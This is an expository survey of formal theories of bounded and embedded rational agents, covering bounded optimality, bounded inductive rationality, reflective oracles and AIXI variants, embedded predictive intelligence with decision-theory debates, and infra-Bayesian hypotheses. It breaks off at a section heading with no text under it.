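A perfectly rational agent must be the best among all functions from observations to acts, including functions that no program on the machine M can compute in time. Under tournament rules, a chess program that searches every line to the end will lose on time. A bounded-optimal program has the highest expected score of any program the machine can run under the same time limit. If M's memory is finite, L_M, the set of programs M can run, always contains a bounded-optimal program. Bounded optimality also ends the regress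 of reasoning about how to reason, because whether a program is the best one for its machine doesn't depend on anybody deciding that it is.

Russell and Subramanian apply the definition to mail-sorting machines that must route each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose a machine has three procedures for reading an address and acts on the best result it has when the next letter arrives. The fast procedure takes 2 seconds and has an expected value of 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and has a value of 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and has a value of 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 8 seconds, the best program runs the slow procedure. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slow procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The medium one is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence of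 the three does better.

Which program is best depends on the machine and on the environments the designer has in mind. For a single bet on a remote digit of pi, the best program simply prints the correct digit. A designer who doesn't know the digit would have to average over ten environments, one for each possible digit, although nine of them are logically impossible. This definition of the best program therefore leaves the designer to solve the problem of logical uncertainty.

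It also gives little guidance on finding the program. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2^67,000,000 programs, and Russell and Subramanian had not identified the best one for chess. They could construct optimal agents only for simple cases like the mail sorter. For harder cases they propose a looser standard, under which a program is good enough if, on a machine k times faster, it would do at least as well as any other program on the original machine, for some fixed k. A program can meet this standard without knowing the deadline by running in turn the programs that are best for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. In the example with three procedures, running this sequence on a machine four times as fast gives a result at least as good as the original machine running its best program, whenever the interruption comes.

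Cognitive scientists use the same idea to study people, and call the method resource-rational analysis. They work out the ideal way to do a task, look at where people fall short of it, and use the errors to guess at limits on memory or time. They then derive the best strategy for a mind with those limits and test it against new behaviour. The new tests are needed because a theorist who can choose the limits after seeing the errors can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Computer scientists have started to describe AI agents in similar terms. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) defines agency partly as the pursuit of goals with bounded resources.

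### Hypotheses that make promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, also compare an agent with a set of programs, but they want the agent to learn from experience which programs to follow. They think no theory could tell an agent how best to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. Their agent instead faces an endless series of decisions and has to choose well in the long run.

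In each round, the agent sees a finite set of options, takes one, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't assume that there is a fact about this. An example shows why. The agent can take a sure 0.5, or an option that gives 1 if the agent's own program takes the sure 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always takes the more valuable option can't exist here, because it would know which option it was going to take. If that were the sure 0.5, the other option would be worth 1 and the agent would take it instead. If it were the other option, that option would be worth 0 and the agent would take the sure 0.5.

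In this theory, a hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward h_t in each round t. The agent also announces an estimate e_t of its reward before receiving the actual reward r_t. A bounded inductive agent must satisfy two conditions.

1. It doesn't overestimate. In the long run, the average of e_t − r_t is at most zero.
2. It covers every hypothesis in some chosen class, such as all those computable within a certain time limit. If h_t is higher than e_t in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test the hypothesis infinitely often by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of r_t − h_t over those tests, must fall without limit as the rejections continue.

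The first condition keeps the agent's estimates from being too high, and the second from being too low. Suppose that in every round the agent can take a sure 0.6 or bet on a new remote binary digit of pi, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The hypothesis "take the sure option, and expect 0.6" is always right about what it earns, so its record never falls and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.6 from some round onwards. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits, it must take the sure option in nearly every round to do so.

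If the sure thing pays 0.4 instead, the relevant hypothesis is "bet on the digit, and expect 0.49". Its record rises by about 0.01 per test, so the agent must eventually expect at least 0.49, and it can earn that much only by betting.

Oesterheld and colleagues explain why the theory would fail if it dropped promises and had the agent follow whichever policy has earned the most reward. Suppose that each option is a number and that choosing it gives that number as the reward. One policy takes the largest number on offer. Another takes the smallest number above 0.5, or the largest number if none is above 0.5. If the agent happens to test the first policy only in rounds where every number is small, the second will look better. Promises prevent this, because the first policy can promise exactly the largest number on offer and will keep that promise whenever the agent tests it.

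### A round of the auction

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one. Each hypothesis has an account in an imaginary currency. In every round, it bids the reward it promises, or everything in its account if that is less. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses that bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward the agent gets. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, for example 1/(n × i²) for the i-th hypothesis in round n.

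Suppose that in round 100 the agent faces the offer described earlier, where the "safe" option pays 0.5 and the "risky" one pays 0 whenever the agent takes it. The table shows what happens to three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Recommends | Promise | Account before | Bid | Account after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risky | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | Safe | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.6025 |
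| 3 | Safe | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 2.0011 |

Hypothesis 1 wins, so the agent takes the risky option and gets nothing. The hypothesis loses the 0.70 it paid and has only its allowance of 0.01 left. In round 101, hypothesis 2 wins with a bid of 0.50, the agent takes the safe option, and hypothesis 2 gets its 0.50 back.

If the agent keeps facing the same offer, hypothesis 1 can't outbid hypothesis 2 again until about round 165. It then loses its money again, and each wait is about 65% longer than the last. The agent will never stop taking the risky option altogether, but by round one million it will have taken it only about 18 more times.

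The allowances make both conditions hold. A hypothesis can overbid only with money from its allowance or its earlier profits, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowances. With the formula above, that total is at most about 24 after a million rounds, or 0.00002 per round. Each hypothesis also receives an unlimited amount over time, so if its account is still too low for its promises, it must have lost an unlimited amount in tests, as the second condition requires.

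The auction takes little computation. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld explained that a logical inductor has to search for a set of prices that balance, while this agent only has to find the highest bid. The agent needs more computing time than its hypotheses are allowed, but only slightly more. If it could run within the same limit, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting that hypothesis without ever testing it.

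### What such an agent earns

The first theorem about rewards concerns easy options. Suppose that in every round t some option pays at least L_t whenever the agent takes it, and that an efficient program can identify this option and calculate L_t. Then the agent's long-run average reward will be at least the average of L_t. So nobody can keep extracting money from the agent if it could take a guaranteed sum instead.

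This theorem also resolves the five-and-ten problem. The hypothesis "take the ten, and expect ten" always predicts the reward correctly, so the agent must learn to take the ten. An agent built on a logical inductor could take the five forever, because it never had to test its low estimate of the reward for taking the ten.

The second theorem covers lotteries that the agent can't predict. Suppose that an option's rewards have averages μ_t that an efficient program can calculate, but otherwise look random to any method that uses no more computing power than the agent has. The agent will then earn at least the average of μ_t in the long run. For example, if the agent can't predict remote decimal digits of pi, it learns to choose a ticket that pays 1 if one such digit is 7, which is worth 0.1, over a sure 0.08. Another theorem gives the same result for genuinely random rewards.

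These theorems resemble results about regret, the gap between the reward an agent received and what the best rule in some class would have received. Oesterheld and colleagues reject regret as a standard of rationality because it depends on rewards for options the agent didn't take. In one of their examples, an agent takes option 1 with probability p and otherwise takes option 2. Option 1 gives a reward of 0.25 + 0.5p, and option 2 gives 0.25p more. An agent that always takes option 1 receives 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have given 1. An agent that always takes option 2 has no regret but receives only 0.25, so minimising regret also minimises reward in this example. Defenders of causal decision theory might accept that conclusion, but it is a strange one for a standard of successful learning.

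### Agents that learn from each other

When two bounded inductive agents play a game repeatedly, each earns, on average, at least the largest amount that a single fixed move would guarantee it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a "folk theorem", named after similar results in game theory: for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their guaranteed amounts, some pair of bounded inductive agents will settle into a pattern arbitrarily close to it.

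In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 0.9, and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore guarantees a player at least 0.3. Two agents may learn to cooperate in nearly every round, which gives each more than that guarantee. They may also learn a pattern in which both cooperate in 60% of rounds and only the second defects in the other 40%. The first then averages 0.36 and the second 0.72, which are also above 0.3.

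The proof shows why the theory permits so much. Suppose that both agents usually cooperate and estimate their rewards at 0.5. The hypothesis "defect, and expect 0.9" promises more, so each agent must test it. But all these tests can fall in a small share of rounds in which the other agent also defects. Defecting then earns a reward of only 0.3, so the hypothesis's record gets worse with every test. Defecting against a cooperator would earn 0.9, but the hypothesis is never tested in such a round. Promises protect a hypothesis from unfair tests when it can work out each round's reward, but here the reward depends on the other agent's move, which it can't predict.

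Folk theorems in ordinary game theory rely on players who give up something now to avoid punishment later. The agents here consider only the current round, so they cooperate for a different reason. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld explains that an agent playing against an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate because the copy always makes the same move, so the agent gets a high reward whenever it cooperates and a low one whenever it defects.

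This kind of cooperation may be fragile. If one agent's hypotheses can base their recommendations on something the other agent doesn't use, such as the colour of a pixel on a wall, the first agent can defect while the other cooperates. In Oesterheld's experiments, the agents generally learned to defect, although their hypotheses were simple and not designed to coordinate. He was unsure whether cooperation could arise without tuning the two agents to be nearly identical. The folk theorem shows only that cooperation is compatible with this kind of rationality, not that rational agents will cooperate.

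### Choices that others predict

In Newcomb's problem, these agents learn to take one box because the hypothesis that recommends doing so correctly predicts a large reward. Oesterheld and colleagues say that in such cases their agents generally make the choices that evidential decision theory recommends, though they don't need to calculate any conditional probabilities.

The result depends on the predictor foreseeing the agent's tests as well as its usual choices. A predictor that runs the agent's program can foresee both, because the agent need not use randomness. But if the predictor knows only the agent's habits, an agent that usually takes both boxes will draw the wrong conclusion from its tests, as the exploring agents discussed earlier did.

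Researchers also disagree about whether one-boxing counts in the theory's favour. Neal argues that the prisoner's dilemma resembles a version of Newcomb's problem in which causal decision theory is right. On his view, two agents that learned to cooperate because they are similar would have learned to make a mistake. But these agents would earn 0.6 a round, while a pair of defectors would earn 0.3, so it is hard to call their cooperation a failure under a theory of learning from rewards.

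More recent work applies other formal tools to these problems. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs, including those about itself and about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. This explains more directly why similar agents cooperate, but it relies on the agents' beliefs, whereas bounded inductive agents rely on tests. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an agent that chose the best policy against imperfect predictors, but its designers had given it full information about the rewards.

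### The price of learning by trial

A bounded inductive agent tries the options that seem promising and keeps track of the results. It does not need logical omniscience or a theory of what would have happened if it had chosen differently. This makes it the first agent in this series of proposals with both limited computing power and guarantees about the rewards it earns.

The guarantees hold only over an endless series of decisions, so they don't apply to a choice that an agent makes once. Even in the long run, they concern only averages. For example, an agent that repeatedly has to name a price for a bet on a fair coin will name every price infinitely often, though it will name absurd ones more and more rarely. According to Oesterheld, how fast the agent learns depends on how much it spends on testing other hypotheses and on how soon the right one gets enough money to win, though faster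 funding also helps bad hypotheses.

Logical inductors can test a new trader with little risk by giving it a little money and watching its bets. An agent can't test recommendations about choices this way, because it has to act on them to learn whether they are good. Oesterheld compares the difference to dealing with a person one doesn't yet trust. One can check her forecasts without acting on them, but one has to follow her advice to exercise more to find out whether it is good. To test a hypothesis, an agent therefore has to do what it recommends from time to time, even if the recommendation is disastrous.

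The theory does not treat such disasters as especially bad, because an agent can lose at most 1 in any round and another round always follows. AIXI could refuse forever to pull a lever that might give a high reward or might break everything. A bounded inductive agent would eventually pull it if a hypothesis predicted a high enough reward. If everything then broke, the agent would receive no further reward but would still satisfy both conditions, since any hypothesis that predicted more would be wrong. This is the most serious objection to the theory for an agent that can die or destroy what it cares about.

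The theory also ignores delayed harms. An agent will take a box with a high reward now even if doing so ruins the next thousand rounds. Oesterheld suggested that the auction could give each winner a share of the later rewards, with more distant rewards counting for less, but he had not analysed this in detail. But a hypothesis with a good plan for the next hundred rounds might not win all of them. A worse hypothesis may outbid it in round 50 and spoil the plan, so the first hypothesis has to promise lower rewards from the start.

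## Reflective oracles and agents that predict themselves

Bounded inductive agents learn by trial whether cooperating benefits them. An agent that plans ahead has to predict what other agents will do, while they may be trying to predict it. If two agents tried to simulate each other, they would never finish, but a Bayesian agent can start with a class of policies the other player might be following. If the other's actual policy is in the class, the agent's predictions converge to the truth. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if this condition holds for every player in a repeated game, the players come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody would gain by changing policy alone.

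### The missing hypothesis

Getting the other's policy into the class is the hard part. Suppose two players face a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. In each round, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 5 while the other gets 0. Each is almost sure that the other plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's last move. The best reply is to play tit for tat for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which scores 32 instead of 30. Neither player's class contains that policy. If both add it and come to think it likely, the best reply becomes defecting in the last two rounds, which neither class contains either.

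In this game the process ends once both players defect in every round, but in an open-ended game it may never end. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues describe the general pattern in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*: enlarging one class changes an agent's beliefs and therefore its best policy, and the new policy may be missing from the class that describes that agent.

A solution would be a class that contains the best policies of the agents who use it. Small classes of this kind are easy to find. If each player considers only the possibility that the other always defects, the best reply is to always defect, and both players are right. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class with the same property. AIXI's class of all computable environments is large enough, but it doesn't contain AIXI.

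### An oracle that may toss a coin

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) supplied the tool that later solutions use. A halting oracle can answer questions about ordinary programs, but not about programs that consult it. Questions about those programs require a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation. A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that consult that same oracle. Each query asks whether a given program, run on a given input, prints 1 with probability greater than a given number p. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

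This exception prevents paradoxes. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never print 1, so the answer would be wrong. If the oracle always answered no, the program would always print 1, and the answer would be wrong again. But the oracle can answer by tossing a fair coin. The program then prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the one case in which the oracle may answer randomly.

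Games work the same way. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, one player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each asks the oracle whether the opponent is more likely to show heads than tails, and plays the best reply. If the first player's probability of heads were above 1/2, the second would always show tails, so the first would always show tails too, a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 fails for a similar reason. So both players must show heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. Neither player has to toss a coin, because the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

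Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can be consistent for all programs at once. Its answers are partly arbitrary for programs that may run forever. If a program prints 1 with probability 0.5, prints 0 with probability 0.3 and runs forever with probability 0.2, the oracle may answer as if the program prints 1 with any fixed probability from 0.5 to 0.7.

### Agents that can consider their equals

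*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses reflective oracles to build the large class, which contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can generate. An agent can use the same oracle to work out its predictions and compare its options, so its policy is also a program with access to the oracle. Combining such an agent with a computable environment gives another program of this kind, so every agent's hypotheses include worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves this for every prior that a program can approximate from below. AIXI with this larger class of hypotheses is known as reflective AIXI.

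Reflective AIXI is in one respect easier to compute than AIXI, although it considers more worlds. Leike and colleagues showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI therefore has an "anytime" algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment to give its best guess so far. AIXI itself isn't known to have one unless its actions need only be approximately optimal. This seems to be partly because a reflective oracle never has to detect an exact tie.

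In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) tightened the proofs and extended them to players with different sets of actions and percepts. They showed that a class of limit-computable strategies has a grain of truth in every computable game. Some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even if the players initially know neither the rules nor each other's strategies. This answers the question that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem left open, though a player can never tell whether its guesses have stopped changing.

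Reflective AIXI still treats its own actions as inputs from outside. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, also predicts its own actions. It has one set of beliefs about its environment and another about its own policy. At each step, it takes the action that looks best, assuming it will then behave as it predicts. It plans only one step ahead, but it gradually learns to predict its own improvements. Once it expects its later self to plan one step ahead, its own plan in effect covers two steps, and so on.

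For this to work, the agent's actual policy must be among the policies it considers, which Catt and colleagues assumed without proof. Reflective oracles make the assumption true. Catt and colleagues also conjectured that all reasonable classes of hypotheses meet a further condition, which ensures that the agent ends up planning as well as AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture. For some choices of programming language, a simplicity prior leaves an agent with a fixed planning depth permanently short of the policy that is best by its own beliefs. An agent that plans further ahead as time passes avoids the problem.

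### Hypotheses about whole universes

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself apart from its beliefs about the world, so nothing it does can tell it anything about other agents like itself. Meulemans and colleagues merge the two sets of beliefs. Their hypotheses are "universes", programs that generate the agent's actions and percepts as one sequence, a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 …, and may contain other agents as well. The agent's prediction is an average over universes,

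ρ(history) = Σ w(λ) × λ(history),

where w(λ) is the prior weight of universe λ. The agent updates these weights after its own actions as well as after its percepts.

To plan, the agent uses ρ(e | history, a) to estimate how likely each percept e is after each action a, and picks the policy with the highest expected reward. An action can change these predictions through its effects within each universe. It can also change them by giving evidence about which universe the agent is in, because it rules out universes in which the agent would have acted differently. Counting this evidence makes the theory a version of evidential decision theory (EDT).

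The calculation breaks down if ρ gives an action probability zero, as in the choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require ρ to give every action a nonzero probability after every history. Including one universe in which everything happens at random ensures this.

None of joint AIXI's hypotheses describe the process that produces its own actions. Appendix G of the paper turns this failure into five conditions for a theory of a single embedded agent. The theory must supply classes of policies, environments and universes, and a prior over the universes, such that:

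1. The policies include every computable policy.
2. The environments include every computable environment.
3. The universes include every computable universe.
4. Any of these policies, acting in any of these environments, produces one of these universes.
5. At least one of these policies plans by averaging over all these universes.

Joint AIXI can't meet both of the last two conditions. If its policy is in the class, the universe formed by its interaction with a simple environment may fall outside the class. A second list of conditions, for several agents, adds that when some players' policies are fixed, the resulting environment must also be in the class.

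Reflective oracles satisfy both lists. Meulemans and colleagues also offer an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about the average prediction ρ, such as whether ρ assigns a probability above p to the next bit being 1. The average covers programs that use this oracle, so ρ in effect predicts agents that use ρ. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists but don't know whether it is unique.

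The inductor prevents programs that run forever from adding arbitrary amounts to the predictions. But all agents that use it must share one prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action. So they can't plan over an infinite future, but they can look further ahead, and more accurately, as time goes on.

### A prisoner's dilemma between similar agents

Suppose that an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. It gives probability 0.6 to the hypothesis that the other player is an exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as independent of its own. Before choosing, it thinks any given policy is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Its probabilities for the four outcomes are then:

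| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent defects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If it defects, the other player defects with probability 0.8. Defecting is therefore worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, which is less than 2.4, so the agent cooperates.

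More generally, let q be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. Cooperating is worth 3q, and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q. Cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. In this example, that requires a probability above 3/7 that the other player is a copy. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would put the other player's probability of cooperating at 0.5 whichever choice it made itself, so it would value cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3.

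Agents can also learn that they are alike. Meulemans and colleagues consider two copies of an agent that play a game repeatedly, care only about the current round, and aren't told that they are copies. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

Suppose each agent starts with a probability of 0.1 for "copy". Both defect at first, and each matching round is evidence for "copy", which is stronger the more surprising the match is. If a policy drawn from the prior had a 1/2 chance of defecting against a defector in round one, a 1/4 chance of defecting in both of the first two rounds, and so on, then the probability of "copy" would be 47% after three rounds and 64% after four, and both agents would cooperate from round five on. But if policies that always defect against a defector have more than 1/9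 of the prior weight, the matches never become surprising enough to make the agents switch, and both defect forever.

### Equilibria for agents that resemble each other

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers changing its policy assumes that the others will keep theirs. This assumption rules out cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even between copies of the same agent. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent chooses the best policy given its own beliefs. These beliefs must correctly predict what actually happens, but they may link the agent's actions to those of others.

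Mutual cooperation qualifies. Suppose an agent assigns probability 1 − ε to "both cooperate" and ε to "both defect". However small ε is, the agent is certain that if it defected, the other would too, so cooperating is its best response. In the limit as ε goes to zero, its prediction of mutual cooperation is exactly right.

Meulemans and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for infinitely repeated games in which every agent sees all the moves and knows its own payoffs. Suppose each agent's hypotheses include the true universe and each agent gives every action some probability after every history. Then for any ε above zero, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents are in a subjective embedded equilibrium up to an error of ε in their predictions. A similar theorem holds when agents must learn the rules and observe different things, though their private experiences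 may then be correlated.

A subjective embedded equilibrium allows agents to hold different beliefs about what would follow from moves that nobody makes. An embedded equilibrium is stricter because it requires all agents to evaluate such moves using the same publicly known probabilities, which describe how the agents' policies are related. If all the agents in a repeated game use the same average over universes, their behaviour comes close to an approximate embedded equilibrium.

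Agents don't need to see themselves as part of the world to cooperate like this. When the rules are unknown, a separate agent can consider the hypothesis that its environment copies its action. Two such agents also learn to cooperate if they give that hypothesis enough weight. Meulemans and colleagues show that the two kinds of agent have the same subjective equilibria in this general setting. However, the separate agent falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other's, and it has no obvious reason to give much weight to a world that copies it. The embedded agent doesn't need the false belief, and Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity gives it the reason that the separate agent seems to lack.

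### Why a simplicity prior links the agent to its world

Suppose describing an agent's policy takes 1,000 bits. Describing a universe that contains this agent and an unrelated one of similar complexity takes about 2,000 bits, while describing a universe with two copies of the agent takes perhaps 1,010, because the program can use the same code twice. A simplicity prior therefore assigns a much higher probability to the universe with two copies.

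Meulemans and colleagues measure this link by

S = log [w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν))],

where π is the policy and ν the rest of universe λ. If the prior treats the agent and its surroundings as independent, S is zero for every universe, and the embedded agent behaves just like a separate one. With base-2 logarithms, S for the two copies is roughly 1,000 + 1,000 − 1,010 = 990. They prove that under a simplicity prior S has no upper limit, whatever programming language defines simplicity. Exact copies aren't required, since policies and environments that share a subroutine can also be strongly linked.

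This is a good reason not to assume independence, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation. The theorem shows that some pairs of policy and environment are strongly linked, but it doesn't show that the chance of a matching choice is above 5/7 in any particular encounter. Meulemans and colleagues also concede that a prior can link policies to environments very strongly and still give exactly the same predictions as one that treats them as independent. Taking the link into account never makes the agent's predictions worse on average over the universes it considers possible.

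### Can uncertainty replace logical counterfactuals?

Functional decision theory (FDT) relies on logical counterfactuals, which still lack a satisfactory definition. Meulemans and colleagues think their agent doesn't need them. It doesn't know which program it is, so "I cooperate" and "I defect" are both possible as far as it knows. When it considers cooperating, it looks at the universes in which it cooperates, many of which contain similar agents that cooperate too. Conditional probability alone therefore leads it to the conclusion FDT was designed to reach.

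They also argue against CDT. They think treating an action as an intervention is right for an agent that really is outside the system. But an embedded agent's choice is one of the events in the universe, and nothing intervenes from outside. They think treating that choice as an intervention throws away evidence and so leads to worse predictions.

A causal theorist can accept every prediction and still reject the conclusion. She agrees that if she cooperates, her copy has probably cooperated too. But her choice doesn't affect the copy's, so she gets more by defecting, whatever the copy does. On her view, evidence about the copy helps her forecast her payoff but shouldn't guide her choice. She can also point out that the separate agent in the copying world cooperates because it is wrong about what its action causes. The embedded agent is right about this and cooperates anyway, so a false belief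 can't excuse what looks to her like a mistake.

Meulemans and colleagues give two other reasons for conditioning on actions. It makes new kinds of cooperation possible, and it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. The first counts only if such cooperation is rational, which is the point in dispute, and the second is about engineering convenience. Embedded copies earn more than causal ones, but as in Newcomb's problem, higher earnings can't settle which choice is rational.

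The claim about logical counterfactuals holds up better than the argument against CDT. The theory gives every option a definite value, which FDT can't do on its own. But the value of an option the agent never takes comes from the prior, and experience may never correct it.

### Self-fulfilling pessimism and a shared oracle

Proposition 4.29 of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that, for any environment and any deterministic policies, some set of beliefs makes those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, an agent may always take a five-dollar bill instead of a ten because it believes that universes in which it takes the ten pay nothing. It never takes the ten, so all its predictions come true. In general environments, then, the equilibrium condition alone rules out no deterministic behaviour, and which behaviour an agent settles on depends on its prior.

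AIXI has the same weakness when its prior is dogmatic, but evidential reasoning may make it worse. A separate agent is deterred from deviating only if it believes that doing so would cause a disaster, whereas an embedded agent can be deterred just by believing that deviating would be a sign that it lives in a bad universe. The agent at Troll Bridge similarly treats crossing as a sign that its reasoning is faulty. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting Thompson sampling, but they acknowledge that such exploration can do permanent harm and regard safe exploration as an open problem.

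The theory also requires far more computing power than any real agent has, because its agents and some of the worlds they consider are incomputable. Any practical approximation will probably leave the true universe out of its hypotheses, and nobody has shown how quickly the benefits would then disappear.

All the agents must also consult the same oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each asks the oracle which side the other will take and then takes the same side. "Both left" and "both right" are equally consistent, and the oracle's answers already fix which one happens. If each driver had her own oracle, they could crash even if each oracle were consistent. Meulemans and colleagues call the shared oracle's ready-made agreement "precomputed consistency" and would like agents to reach agreement without it.

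Rewards still arrive as part of the agent's percepts, as they do for AIXI, so the theory makes no progress on goals about the world. It also doesn't cover cases where the agent or its surroundings change the agent's policy. Wyeth and Hutter raise a related problem for reflective AIXI, which is that the model's assumption of unlimited computation makes it unclear how the agent would treat a chance to improve itself.

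## Infra-Bayesianism and worlds too large to model

A reflective oracle lets an agent's hypotheses include the true world, but no real computer has one. An agent on a real computer has to learn from hypotheses that leave out most of the world, including much of the agent itself. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish infra-Bayesianism, a theory for such agents. Its hypotheses describe some features of the world and leave the rest open.

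### Confident and wrong

A Bayesian has no guarantee of learning the truth if none of her hypotheses is true. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy points out that an error about one part of the world can spoil beliefs about another. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits, and an agent starts with two hypotheses it considers equally likely.

| | Chance that an even-numbered bit is 1 | Chance that an odd-numbered bit is 1 |
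|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 70% | 30% |
| Second hypothesis | 30% | 90% |
| True world | 70% | 100% |

The first hypothesis is right about the even bits, but the second fits the odd bits so much better that each pair of bits multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.1 on average. After 20 pairs, the odds are typically about four million to one. If someone offers the agent $1 bets at even odds on the even bits, it will bet on 0 every time and lose an average of 40 cents per bet, and more evidence will only make it more confident in the second hypothesis.

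In other cases, the agent's beliefs never settle. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed bias and considers every bias equally likely. The coin actually lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. At the end of each run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that just came up, but the next run is twice as long and consists entirely of the other side.

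Bayesians do worse when an opponent can predict them. In Gelb's main example, the predictor Omega chooses one of two yes-no questions to put to Bob, who thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely for each. Bob may bet on either answer or decline. He gains $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. He assumes his bet doesn't affect the answer, so one of the two bets always seems to have at least an even chance of winning and to be worth at least 5 cents, and he always bets. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so Omega can choose a question he will get wrong the other three quarters of the time. Bob then loses an average of 47.5 cents a round.

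### Hypotheses that leave things open

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. In the basic version it is a credal set, a closed set that contains every mixture of its members. For example, the hypothesis "every even bit is 0" is the set of all distributions that assign probability 1 to every even bit being 0, whatever they imply about the odd bits, which may follow no computable rule. In an earlier interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy contrasts this with Bayesians' "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". Bayesians can't avoid that belief because they can only use hypotheses simple enough for them to compute.

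*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. The robot can use ordinary probabilities to predict how objects move, but it has only a set of distributions for how people behave, because their behaviour may depend on its past actions in ways it can't foresee.

Economists call uncertainty "Knightian" when one can't express it as a probability. Infra-Bayesian agents handle it by valuing each policy at its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, then choosing the policy with the highest value.

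Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a coin lands heads, and the chance of heads may be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The agent can have either the ticket or a sure 0.4. An infra-Bayesian agent values the ticket at its worst case, 0.3, so it takes the sure 0.4. A Bayesian who considers every chance in the range equally likely values the ticket at 0.5 and chooses the ticket. A ticket on tails is also worth only 0.3 to the infra-Bayesian agent. But if it can toss a fair coin of its own to choose between the two tickets, it has a 0.5 chance of winning whatever the chance of heads, so it prefers this to the sure 0.4.

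An agent can assign ordinary prior probabilities to several such hypotheses. If it gives 0.8 to "the coin is fair" and 0.2 to "the chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7", the ticket on heads is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46, and the agent takes it. In the example with the bits, the agent could use two hypotheses that disagree about the even bits and leave the odd bits open. The odd bits would then favour neither hypothesis, and the agent would learn the truth about the even ones.

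Gelb's infra-Bayesian character, Ingrid, avoids losing to Omega in a similar way. Her hypothesis covers every way Omega might choose the question. For any answers she might give, at least one of those ways makes betting worth less than 0. Declining is always worth 0, so she declines.

### Keeping to a plan

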